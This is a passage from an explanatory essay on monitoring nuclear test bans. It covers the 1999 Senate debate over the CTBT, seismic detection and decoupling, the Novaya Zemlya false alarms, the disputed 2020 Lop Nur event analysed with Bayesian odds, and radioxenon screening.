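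Verification was only one reason for the defeat. In the Congressional Record (1999) for 12 October, Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire said his most serious concern was whether American weapons would remain safe and reliable without testing. The director of Los Alamos had told senators that computer simulations were not yet accurate enough to provide maximum confidence in the weapons. Other opponents objected that the ban was permanent, or that states such as North Korea could build simple weapons without testing them. Partisanship also contributed to the defeat.

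### The opponents' case

Richard Shelby, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, told Helms's committee that he was not confident the United States could "detect any and all nuclear explosions prohibited under the Treaty". He was more confident about monitoring larger explosions at known test sites than small or muffled ones, which he thought might still help a state develop or improve weapons. He cited a classified 1997 intelligence estimate and said newer information would make its conclusions even more pessimistic.

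Helms pointed out that four former directors of central intelligence opposed the treaty. A fifth, Stansfield Turner, supported it. Lott quoted one of the four opponents, James Woolsey, who did not believe anyone could verify a ban on explosions of every size, partly because a country could cheat by setting off devices in caverns. Richard Lugar's opposition carried particular weight because he had often backed arms control. He doubted that the treaty's verification and enforcement provisions would dissuade other countries from testing.

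Lott also cited a speech by Larry Turnbull, chief scientist of the intelligence community's arms control staff, who considered decoupling credible for many countries and said it could weaken a seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. Lott said a 70-kiloton test could therefore look like a one-kiloton test, and that the treaty's network would not be able to detect it. Helms made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test and said North Korea, China and Russia could all carry out significant tests without detection.

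Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, made an argument that did not depend on such large explosions. He told the Senate that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero while others experimented up to the limit of detection. This argument requires only that tests below the limit be useful.

### The supporters' case

The treaty's supporters acknowledged that some tests could go undetected. Asked whether states could cheat without detection, Defense Secretary William Cohen answered yes. He said the United States would miss some muffled tests, but "from a national security perspective, we do not need to" catch them all. He said it would detect tests large and numerous enough to undermine its nuclear deterrent. Senator Carl Levin, who read out this answer, added that Cohen and the country's top general had seen the same intelligence as the opponents.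 Bob Kerrey, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said no treaty could meet a standard of absolute verification.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped create the first thermonuclear weapons, said that a useful test of both stages of such a weapon, the fission primary and the secondary it ignites, needs more than about ten kilotons, which the network would clearly detect. A new nuclear state might want to test a simpler five-kiloton fission weapon, but it would have little chance of hiding the explosion. At one kiloton, the network would have a good probability of detecting a test anywhere in the world. It might sometimes miss a test of 100 tonnes, and it would very likely miss a "hydronuclear" test, which releases less energy than four pounds of explosive. Garwin thought tests this small had little military value.

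Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked what the Senate would risk by approving the treaty, since without it other countries could test "without cheating, and without limit". Specter made a similar argument, conceding that monitoring would miss some low-yield tests but considering this a small risk compared with a nuclear arms race between India and Pakistan, both of which had tested in 1998.

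Garwin's ten-kiloton figure came from a 1995 study he wrote with other members of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. Ten kilotons was the size of test the United States might need to certify the repair of a serious defect in one of its own weapons, which is not quite the same as the smallest test from which Russia could learn something. The study also discusses tests of about 500 tonnes, which can start the fusion of the "boost" gas that raises a primary's yield. It reports an argument that such a test could give some confidence in the primary's full yield.

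Past American practice supports Garwin's position, though less strongly than it seems. Sykes reports that American tests between 1980 and 1984 most often had yields of 7 to 20 kilotons, and that only about 5% were below one kiloton. But the United States had no reason to keep those explosions small. A state trying to hide its tests might accept much less information from each one.

### Checking the 70-kiloton claim

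Lott's division was correct, but his conclusion did not follow, because the network was designed to detect explosions as small as one kiloton and had already detected a smaller one. *Verifying the CTBT* (Meier, 1999) reports that in August 1998 nine of the network's stations, some as far away as Australia and North America, detected a 100-tonne chemical explosion in Kazakhstan. Even a year later, only about a third of the planned stations were reporting. A 70-kiloton test that decoupling made look like one kiloton would probably still have set off an alarm.

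The chamber would also have had to be very large. Sykes cites a calculation by Congress's former technology office that fully decoupling a five-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of 820 metres requires a spherical cavity with a radius of at least 43 metres. At the same depth, 70 kilotons would need a radius of about 104 metres. A deeper cavity could be smaller, but Sykes says air-filled cavities in salt are unstable below about 1,000 metres.

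For hard rock, Turnbull had used a chart that appeared to show existing cavities large enough for tests of up to 15 kilotons. Sykes thinks this figure is ten times too high, because the cavities are too shallow to contain such explosions. Turnbull also listed two Soviet mine explosions as evasive tests, but one had fractured ore, the other had reduced methane in a coal mine, and neither was decoupled. North Korea has no significant salt deposits. The network has since detected all six North Korean tests, but this does not refute Helms, because as far as anyone knows North Korea did not try to muffle them.

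A week before the vote, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America said that hidden tests were credible only for countries with long testing experience, and only up to a few kilotons. Sykes gives a similar limit for Russia. He thinks monitors could detect decoupled tests in Russian salt from a few kilotons upwards if decoupling weakens the seismic signal by the full factor of 70, and from less than one kiloton if the factor is 20. So the 60- and 70-kiloton claims were wrong by a factor of ten or more, but even Sykes, a strong supporter of the treaty, accepted that a test larger than the 500 tonnes discussed by JASON might go undetected.

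### One detection curve, two standards

Shelby wanted monitoring that could detect any violation, while Cohen applied the standard that arms control officials call effective verification. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, had given the usual definition of that standard in 1988. It requires the United States to discover a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

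A detection curve gives the chance of detecting an explosion of each size. Suppose a network has a 90% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 4, the level for which Sykes says the IMS was designed, and a 50% chance at magnitude 3.7. The 50% point is invented, as is the shape of the curve:

detection probability = Φ((mb − 3.7) ÷ 0.234)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The table converts yields to magnitudes as before, using the hard-rock formula with a slope of 0.75.

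| Yield | What a tester might learn or prove | Coupled | Decoupled by 20 | Decoupled by 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | Little, according to JASON | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100 tonnes | Part of the fission process, perhaps misleadingly | 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 500 tonnes | Whether the boost gas ignites | 99% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 5 kilotons | Whether a simple fission weapon works | over 99.9% | 90% | 32% |
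| 10 kilotons | Whether a primary ignites its secondary | over 99.9% | 99% | 69% |
| 70 kilotons | Lott's example | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

This network fails Shelby's standard because it almost never detects a ten-tonne test. It passes Cohen's standard if only tests of ten kilotons or more are significant and nobody can muffle a test of that size by a factor of 70. If a 500-tonne test is significant, the network also fails Cohen's standard when the tester has a reasonably good cavity. Senators could therefore agree on every number in the last three columns and still vote differently because they disagreed about the second column.

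A presidential directive had also set a more exact goal for the monitoring system, which was to identify evasive explosions of a few kilotons "with high confidence" in broad areas of the globe. At five kilotons, the invented network meets this goal if evasion weakens the signal by a factor of 20, but not by a factor of 70.

Cohen spoke of the number of tests as well as their yield. If a state carries out six tests, each with an independent 32% chance of detection, the chance that the network detects at least one is 1 − 0.68⁶, or about 90%. The results may not be independent, however. If the state uses the same very good cavity every time, the network may miss all six tests for the same reason. The first detection might also come too late for a timely response, after the state has learned what it needed.

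Better sensors do not narrow the gap between the two standards. Suppose the curve shifts down by one magnitude unit, roughly the improvement Sykes claimed for Russia's salt deposits. The chance of detecting a five-kiloton test decoupled by a factor of 70 then rises from 32% to more than 99.9%. A coupled one-tonne test still has less than a 2% chance of detection, although the treaty also bans it.

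The two sides could also quote such different limits because the chance of detection rises gradually with yield. On the invented curve, an explosion with a 90% chance of detection is about six times as powerful as one with a 10% chance. A monitor who wants to be sure of catching a test will quote the larger yield, but a tester has to stay below the smaller one to be sure of escaping. Opponents tended to assume that a cheat could safely test at any yield the monitor could not guarantee to detect, which overstates what a cautious government would risk.

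### An earthquake in the Kara Sea

The CIA's difficulties with Novaya Zemlya began before 1999. On 14 August 1997, American observers saw activity there that resembled preparations for past nuclear tests. Sykes concludes that the Russians were conducting a subcritical experiment, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty allows these experiments, but they use much of the same equipment as a nuclear test.

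Two days later, a small seismic event occurred in the region. The American government first located it using only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia. According to Sykes, someone then entered the position of a past nuclear test as the position of the new event. On 18 August the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered a similar complaint.

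The network's data centre had placed the event well offshore within hours. Over the next few weeks, seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain identified it as a small earthquake under the Kara Sea. In November the CIA announced that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the test site, but said experts could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Sykes considers this statement too cautious. A chemical explosion in the sea would have produced a large peak in the spectrum of the seismic waves, and there was none.

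This was a false alarm in which two kinds of evidence seemed to support each other. Suppose the activity at the site and an event located there each raised the odds of a test tenfold. If they were independent, together they would raise the odds a hundredfold. But if someone placed the event there because of the activity, the location added no evidence, and the odds should have risen only tenfold.

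Waiting would have done little harm. Sykes calculates that if the event had been a coupled nuclear explosion, its yield would have been about 50 tonnes, far below anything Cohen would have called a threat to the American deterrent. A Pentagon official, Harold Smith, later said that the analysts "would have been well advised to wait" for more data. The complaint to Moscow makes more sense if every violation matters, however small.

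### Novaya Zemlya in September 1999

Accounts of the later incidents disagree even on the dates. Meier describes two seismic events near the test site on 8 September. Sykes cites a Washington Times report that dates two suspected tests to 8 and 23 September. An unnamed defence official thought the events of 8 September looked like a covert nuclear test, while someone in the Clinton administration suggested a subcritical experiment. Russia denied both and said it had conducted no subcritical experiments that year.

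Norwegian seismologists continuously calculated the smallest event they would be likely to detect at the test site. On 23 September that threshold was magnitude 1.84, and they detected nothing. Sykes estimated that any explosion that day must have yielded less than about one tonne if coupled, and probably no more than 15 tonnes if fully decoupled in hard rock. The limits were somewhat higher on other days. Nothing made public since has settled what happened on either date.

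More seismometers might not settle the dispute because, as Garwin pointed out, monitors cannot use seismic waves to distinguish an experiment with 200 pounds of chemical explosive from one that also releases as much nuclear energy as a pound of explosive. The extra pound would raise the magnitude by about 0.002, whereas magnitude estimates are often uncertain by 0.1 or more. The JASON study instead recommended cooperative monitoring at the site, where instruments could count the neutrons that a nuclear reaction releases. Meier reports that the American energy secretary offered Russia talks on reciprocal visits and on giving 24 hours' notice of subcritical experiments.

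The incidents supported the opponents' claim that the United States could not verify a ban on explosions of every size. They were much weaker evidence that Russia was cheating, because the CIA would have been just as uncertain after an innocent experiment.

### False alarms in the argument

None of the main arguments on either side included a false-alarm rate, even though the choice between the two sides' standards largely determines how many innocent events someone has to explain. Opponents talked about the violations the network would miss, and supporters about those it would catch.

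A coupled ten-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.2, and roughly 1,000 earthquakes a year are at least that large. Decoupling by a factor of 70 lowers the test's magnitude to 3.8, and about 24,000 earthquakes a year reach that level. A coupled ten-tonne test is below magnitude 3, and monitoring for tests that small means screening close to 180,000 earthquakes a year. If 1% of the earthquakes were mistaken for tests, monitoring at these three levels would produce about 10, 240 and 1,800 false alarms a year. This increase in false alarms was a good argument for Cohen's standard, but the supporters relied mainly on the claim that small tests were useless.

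Shelby warned that the network would "muddy the waters by injecting questionable data" into disputes over compliance. He feared that this would undermine more accurate American information and make it harder for the United States to prove a violation. Outside data did make an American accusation harder to sustain in the Kara Sea case, but that accusation was wrong. His worry is more reasonable for tests below the network's detection limit. If American intelligence had good evidence of a ten-tonne test, other governments might cite the lack of a network detection as evidence against the accusation, although the network would almost never detect a test that small.

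The record at Novaya Zemlya should also have lowered confidence in any new alarm. Sykes lists suspicious seismic events near the site in 1986, 1992, 1995, 1996 and 1997, and attributes all five to small earthquakes. With no prior knowledge of how many such alarms are true, one could apply Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false one to the record. This gives a one-in-seven chance that the next alarm is a real test. Five cases are too few to show that the share of true alarms is close to zero, and they can't be used to estimate how many tests raised no alarm. They do show that officials had repeatedly treated earthquakes as possible tests and that outside analysis had resolved the cases.

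### What the National Academies found

After the vote, the Clinton administration asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the technical questions. The academy's committee reported in 2002 that monitors could detect and identify explosions of one kiloton or more anywhere if nobody tried to hide them, and far smaller ones in much of the northern hemisphere. The committee took seriously both decoupling and the hiding of tests among mine blasts, but concluded that with a complete IMS nobody could confidently hide an underground test larger than one or two kilotons.

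A second committee, in 2012, had ten more years of data and a more complete monitoring network. It found that hiding tests among mine blasts had become less credible. It also found that in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a tester would have to stay below one kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection at 10% or less. That limit applies to a tester who accepts little risk, and monitors would be certain to detect a test only at a higher yield. Even so, the finding refutes the claims about 60 and 70 kilotons. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, had said in 2009 that his fellow Republicans might have been right to vote against the treaty in 1999 but would by then be right to vote for it.

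Shelby's basic point still holds. Neither committee claimed that anyone could verify a ban at zero yield, and the uncertain events at Novaya Zemlya illustrate the difficulty. Robinson's objection is also partly right. The 2012 committee saw some military use in tests of a few hundred tonnes, so "little value" was too dismissive, but the committee did not expect tests that small to let a state develop new strategic weapons with confidence.

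Albright's question also remains open. The committees could estimate what a state might gain by cheating under the treaty, but senators also had to judge what other states would do without the treaty, which they could not learn from seismology.

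## Judging one faint signal: the event of 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur

In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test near Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang, on 22 June 2020. The public evidence is a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75. The IDC screens only events of magnitude 3.5 or higher, and this one is not in its Reviewed Event Bulletin. Seismologists therefore had to judge it individually, mostly from the records of one station.

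### The accusation and the replies

DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests", including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He added that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes, but gave no seismic data. Liang notes that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

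Robert Floyd of the CTBTO responded the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, quote the statement to support their own finding of no sign of a test. But Floyd also said the network could detect tests with yields of about 500 tonnes or more. If the alleged test was too small for the network to identify, its failure to identify one hardly changes the probability that a test took place.

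China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said Washington was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nur test grounds, 720 km away, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The station, Makanchi, belongs to the IMS. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" of anything other than a single explosion.

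Floyd then issued a second statement confirming that the network had detected two very small events of uncertain cause at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible because the first was about identifying a nuclear test and the second was about detecting a signal, but a reader of the first could easily have concluded that the network had recorded nothing.

Yeaw was more careful in Geneva on 23 February, when he called the event a "probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes (Newsday). Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) report in *Nuclear Testing* that he also said more information would be coming, and they note that China's denial did not address the seismic events. Two days later, a Chinese spokesperson again rejected the accusation as "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's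 Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

### Evidence from one good station

Norway's NORSAR found the 09:18 signal independently. Its press release of 19 February, quoted by Liang, says the P waves were strong relative to the S waves, as expected from an explosion. NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one station has a good record, and that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Ben Dando, who heads its seismology and verification work, told Brumfiel that the signal was also weak.

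Having only one station is a problem because an earthquake does not radiate evenly. In some directions it sends out strong P waves and almost no S waves, so a station in one of those directions records a signal like that of an explosion. Stations in other directions would reveal the difference.

Seismologists can do much more with a larger event, such as the earthquake close to the test site on 27 February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) gives it a body-wave magnitude of 4.8. Its signals stood out best from the noise in Central Asia and Alaska and less well in China, Europe and Australia, probably because the earthquake radiated more seismic energy in some directions than in others. The recordings from Central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of China's nuclear tests. The earthquake also shows that a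 seismic event near Lop Nur can be natural. The 2020 event was about two magnitude units smaller, so its ground motion was roughly a hundred times weaker.

The location of the 2020 event is uncertain too. The CTBTO places its two events at 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E, about 59 km apart. Both positions are roughly 870 km from Makanchi, but Yeaw put the explosion 720 km away. The CTBTO's statement gives no error margins.

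An earthquake of about magnitude 4 that struck near Ürümqi 80 minutes after the disputed signal suggests how wide those margins might be. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre placed it about 44 km from its position in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, even though the bulletin's estimate used 19 P-wave arrivals. A separation of 59 km between two much fainter events could be entirely due to error. They may have come from the same place, but it is also hard to show that they came from the test site.

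### An explosion and a collapsing cavity?

In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a study published in August by the German research institute SWP, Rombach (2026) suggests that the first signal was a decoupled nuclear explosion and the second was the cavity collapsing. Whether the two signals came from the same place matters for this explanation. Rombach describes them as two explosions that match neither earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. Floyd called them only "seismic events", and Yeaw spoke of a single explosion.

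A collapse is possible, but pairs of earthquakes can also occur seconds apart, as Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) points out. A collapse also fits poorly with strong decoupling, which depends on the rock springing back almost undamaged. A collapse after 12 seconds would suggest that decoupling had muffled the blast less than planned.

The estimates of size agree better. For a magnitude of 2.75, the usual formulas for hard rock give a coupled explosion of about 5 to 20 tonnes. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) reports that Yeaw estimated 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion or 5 for a conventional one. Dando estimated perhaps tens of tonnes, or hundreds of tonnes and even a kiloton if a cavity muffled the explosion.

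Rombach multiplies Yeaw's 10 tonnes by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 to get at least 200 to 400 tonnes. He argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is circular because the higher figure assumes that someone deliberately muffled the explosion, which is part of what the argument is supposed to show. Without that assumption, the signal requires only about 10 tonnes. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have caused the signal, and that nothing published about it pointed uniquely to an explosion, a nuclear source or the test site. Rombach also calls the evidence inconclusive.

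If the event was a nuclear explosion, it could also have been an accident. Rodgers and Bermudez recall an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tonnes. Rombach replies that an accident would explain only an isolated event, but American officials describe a continuing Chinese programme.

### Satellite images before and after

Satellite images have not settled the question. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared pictures of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the event, and saw no significant activity or change.

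This is weak evidence against a test. The site is large, so an explosion could have happened elsewhere, and one deep in an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible on the surface. Rodgers and Bermudez draw no firm conclusion from the images.

Later construction at Lop Nur is evidence about China's plans rather than about the June event. Renny Babiarz, an image analyst, told Science that two shafts dug there in recent years were "most likely" for nuclear tests with a yield. But Rombach notes that similar construction is visible at the American test site in Nevada and the Russian one on Novaya Zemlya.

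### Thirty candidates in three days

The significance of the event depends partly on how unusual small events are in this part of China. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) used waveform matching to search the IMS data for 21 to 23 June, with 76 past events as templates. The search covered about 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nur and produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. The Reviewed Event Bulletin lists only one event in that area for those three days, the earthquake near Ürümqi.

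Analysts had not checked these 30 candidates. Kitov set the detection threshold to allow each station one detection a minute, so some of them may be false events. But he says that in earlier trials of the method, analysts accepted enough new events to enlarge the official bulletin by 50% to 70%, so some of the candidates are probably real.

Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which is noon to 9 p.m. Xinjiang time. An even spread over the day would put about 11 in that period. Kitov takes the timing as a hint that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. The disputed signal, at 09:18 UTC, also falls in that period.

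The paper does not single out the 09:18 signal or say whether any candidate matches it. Kitov's method could also easily have missed a Chinese nuclear test, because he had no template from one. He took his templates from the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which began four years after China's last announced test. The search therefore helps to show how many innocent events occur in the region, but it is not direct evidence for or against the accusation.

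### Picking one event from years of records

With enough innocent events, a few will look like explosions by chance. Kitov's 30 candidates amount to about 3,650 a year. If all were real and evenly spread, about 50 a year would occur within 50 km of the test site, or 500 in a decade. The true number is probably lower, since some candidates may be false and many lie near known centres of activity elsewhere.

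Suppose that 1% of those 500 events look as much like an explosion in the Makanchi recordings as the 2020 event did. Even without any nuclear tests, there would be about five such signals in ten years on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. An analyst who searched the whole decade for the most suspicious event would therefore almost certainly find one that looked at least as much like an explosion as the 2020 event.

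A signal on 22 June would be stronger evidence of a test if an analyst had picked that date before looking at the seismic records. With 50 innocent events a year, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 13%. If a test would certainly have left a signal, finding any signal that day would multiply the odds of a test by about eight, even before anyone studied the waves. Finding a signal on some day in a search of the whole decade would not change the odds.

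How the American government chose this event therefore matters a great deal. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the government had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, asks why an event from 2020 became news in 2026, and guesses that machine learning has since made it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes. If analysts found the event by running new software over old records, they would have to account for all the other events the software screened.

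### The case for undisclosed intelligence

Christopher Ford, who held DiNanno's present job during the first Trump administration, thinks the government clearly has other evidence. Ford points out that DiNanno spoke of several tests and preparations for more, which nobody could have learned from one faint signal. A government might keep such evidence secret to protect its sources.

Some of the earlier suspicions are public. In a compliance report published in June 2020, the State Department expressed concern about extensive digging at Lop Nur, explosive containment chambers, possible preparations to use the site all year, and China's frequent blocking of data from its own monitoring stations. The report also had a classified annex. Ford says officials had drafted and cleared the report before 22 June, so its concerns cannot have come from the disputed signal. An analyst can therefore use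 them to set a higher prior probability without counting the same evidence twice.

They are still only concerns, and legal experiments without a chain reaction could explain much of the activity. Ford is also not a neutral observer, since he and DiNanno both worked on the 2020 report and he has long argued that the United States should allow itself small nuclear tests. In 1997, American officials wrongly accused Russia after activity at its Arctic test site made a small earthquake look suspicious.

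Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, also takes the accusation seriously. He told Brumfiel that secret intelligence may support it and that it fits years of activity at Lop Nur. China has a motive to test, since it has carried out only 45 known tests and is rapidly expanding its arsenal. But the American government may have had a motive for making the accusation, which DiNanno used to explain President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis".

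Rombach gives some weight to China's failure to offer a convincing explanation, but that failure seems only slightly informative. A government would deny the accusation whether or not it was guilty, and one as secretive as China's might withhold its seismic data in either case.

### The odds under different assumptions

Chemical explosions also produce strong P waves, so strong P waves alone cannot have a high likelihood ratio. If half the small non-nuclear events in the area are mine blasts, strong P waves can at most double the odds that the event was a nuclear test.

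Yeaw's claim that the signal came from a single explosion, unlike a typical mining blast, could therefore matter more than the wave ratio. If a nuclear test always produces a record that looks like a single explosion, and only one innocent event in 20 does, the likelihood ratio is 20. It rises to 200 if only one innocent event in 200 does. The table uses Bayes' rule to combine these invented ratios with four prior beliefs. The first three priors assume 500 innocent events near the site in ten years.

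| Belief before studying the waves | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance that China carried out one test in the decade | 1 to 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| One test in the decade | 1 to 500 | 0.4% | 4% | 29% |
| 25 tests in the decade | 1 to 20 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Intelligence makes it an even bet that this event was a test | 1 to 1 | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |

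Seismologists disagree about which column is right. NORSAR's caution fits a low likelihood ratio, while Yeaw's confidence on 17 February requires a high one. Seismologists could narrow the disagreement by measuring how often earthquakes and mine blasts near Lop Nur produce a record like this one at Makanchi. The disputes about the second signal and the location also bear on the likelihood ratio.

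Which row a reader chooses depends on how often they think China tests and whether they trust the American government's unpublished evidence. With the same likelihood ratio of 20, one reader could put the probability of a test at 4% and another at 95%.

The table also helps in judging DiNanno's flat statement that China conducted a test. Someone who expected one test in the decade would need a likelihood ratio of about 4,500 to reach 90%, and one weak record seems unlikely to provide that. Either the American government has good unpublished evidence, or it is more confident than it should be. People outside the government cannot tell which. A nuclear test remains possible, but the public evidence does not establish even that there was an explosion.

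More seismic records, taken from several sides of the source, could show whether it was an earthquake and whether it was at the test site. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have detailed data from their country's large network, most of which is closed to outsiders. He wants other countries to encourage China to share the relevant records. According to Newsday, Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. If the source turned out to be an explosion, seismologists would still need a different kind of evidence to show that it was nuclear.

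## Second tests: radioactive gas, consultation and on-site inspection

A government that suspects a secret test after a seismic alarm can make a second check by looking for radioactive gas, asking the suspected state for an explanation or, once the CTBT is in force, requesting an inspection.

In the running example, the first detector flags 360 innocent events a year and 0.95 real tests. Suppose a second check with a 90% detection probability and a 0.1% false-alarm rate examines only those events. It keeps 0.86 of the real tests and 0.36 of the innocent events, so the share of alarms that are true rises from 0.26% to about 70%. If the two checks are independent, their likelihood ratios simply multiply:

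odds after both alarms = 1/35,999 × 95 × 900 ≈ 2.4

Requiring both alarms also raises the chance of missing a real test from 5% to 14.5%, because a real test sets off both 85.5% of the time.

Doing the easier second check before sending inspectors also saves work. If inspectors spent 60 days on each of the 361 events flagged per year, about 59 teams would be in the field at any time. After the second check, only 1.2 alarms a year remain.

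### When both checks make the same mistake

The 70% figure depends on the two checks making unrelated errors. Their errors would be related if some of the innocent events that cause a false alarm on the first check always cause one on the second. Mine blasts could do this if both checks use seismic waves to detect explosions.

| Share of first-stage false alarms that always fool the second check | False alarms left per year | Share of alarms that are true |
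|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 70% |
| 1% | 4 | 18% |
| 10% | 36 | 2.3% |
| All | 360 | 0.24% |

This problem could easily go unnoticed in ordinary trials. In the 1% row, the second check's false-alarm rate across all 35,999 innocent events is 0.11%, barely above the 0.10% it would have without the shared error. Among the innocent events that the first check flagged, the rate is 1.1%. Measuring the value of a second check therefore requires testing it on events that the first check wrongly flagged.

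The checks may also miss the same violations, because a state that muffles an explosion will probably try to seal in the gas as well.

Mine blasts don't cause false alarms in monitoring for radioactive xenon, because chemical explosives don't produce the gas. Most false alarms come from reactors and medical isotope plants, whose emissions are unrelated to earthquakes.

### Radioactive xenon

Nuclear fission produces several radioactive forms of xenon, called radioxenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it is more likely than most fission products to escape through cracks in the rock. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* explains that it does not settle on the ground once it is in the air. At least half of the network's 80 planned radionuclide stations are to have radioxenon detectors.

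The stations look for four forms. Hoffman and Berg (2018), in *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon*, give their half-lives as 9.1 hours for xenon-135, 2.2 days for xenon-133m, 5.2 days for xenon-133 and 11.9 days for xenon-131m. (The "m" marks a nucleus with extra energy.)

An explosion makes its fission products all at once, so fresh xenon from it contains a lot of the short-lived forms. Fuel stays in a power reactor for more than a year, which gives the longer-lived forms time to build up. Analysts can therefore compare the activities of two forms to judge where the gas came from, but the ratios change as the gas ages. Liu, Kunkle and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening*, calculated the ratios for a uranium explosion, assuming that the xenon stays mixed with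 the elements that decay into it. The last two rows of the table give the levels above which the IDC flags a sample and the levels that Liu and colleagues propose.

| Time since explosion | 135 to 133 | 133m to 131m | 133m to 133 | 133 to 131m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.9 | 155 | 0.065 | 2,410 |
| 2 days | 1.3 | 118 | 0.053 | 2,250 |
| 5 days | 0.009 | 56 | 0.030 | 1,840 |
| 10 days | under 0.000001 | 13 | 0.011 | 1,240 |
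| 20 days | almost 0 | 1.3 | 0.002 | 634 |
| Current flag | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 1,000 |
| Proposed flag | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 500 |

Two of the current flags do not work. Gas from an explosion falls below the 0.3 level in less than a day, and below the level of 5 for xenon-135 within two days. The wind often takes longer than that to carry it to a station.

Lower thresholds would catch older gas, but gas from civil sources already exceeds some of the current thresholds. Over about ten years at the station in Charlottesville, Virginia, more than 5% of the ratios of xenon-135 to xenon-133 were above 5. More than 5% of the ratios of xenon-133m to xenon-131m were above 2, but fewer than 5% were above 10. Raising the second threshold from 2 to 10 would reduce false alarms, but gas from an explosion would stop being flagged after about 11 days instead of 18.

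Plotting two ratios against each other works better. On such a plot, all the Charlottesville samples, including those that had exceeded a single flag, fell among the civil sources.

### Isotope plants that look like explosions

Medical isotope plants are the largest source of radioxenon in the air. They put uranium targets in a reactor for only five to seven days and then dissolve them, which releases the gas while it is still fresh. If the plant vents the gas promptly, its isotope ratios resemble those from an explosion. Network measurements showed that the two can be indistinguishable, according to *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020).

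Hoffman and Berg studied the plant at Chalk River, Ontario, which stopped making medical isotopes in October 2016. After that, typical xenon-133 levels barely changed at many stations, partly because other producers had increased their output. The reactor at Chalk River kept running for research. It had accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the site's xenon emissions, but that still made it one of the world's larger sources. Many samples taken in Ottawa during this period looked like gas from a nuclear explosion, whether analysts used three forms of xenon or four. Hoffman and Berg conclude that screening samples only by the ratios between these forms would produce many false alarms.

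*Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection* goes too far in calling xenon "undisputable evidence" of a nuclear test. Xenon shows that fission took place somewhere, but ruling out a civil source may require emission records from the plants. Such records could remove many false alarms if the operators report accurately. Even with them, a large civil release can still mask a weaker one from a test.

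The IDC also compares each xenon sample with earlier ones from the same station, such as those from the past year. A sample is Level A if it contains no detectable xenon, Level B if the amount is normal for the station, and Level C if it is abnormally high. How often a station records an abnormal sample therefore depends partly on where the IDC sets the threshold. Forty stations that each take one or two samples a day collect 14,600 to 29,200 a year. If 5% of samples exceeded the threshold in a year without nuclear tests, the network would record about 730 to 1,460 abnormal samples.

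### Tracing the gas back to a source

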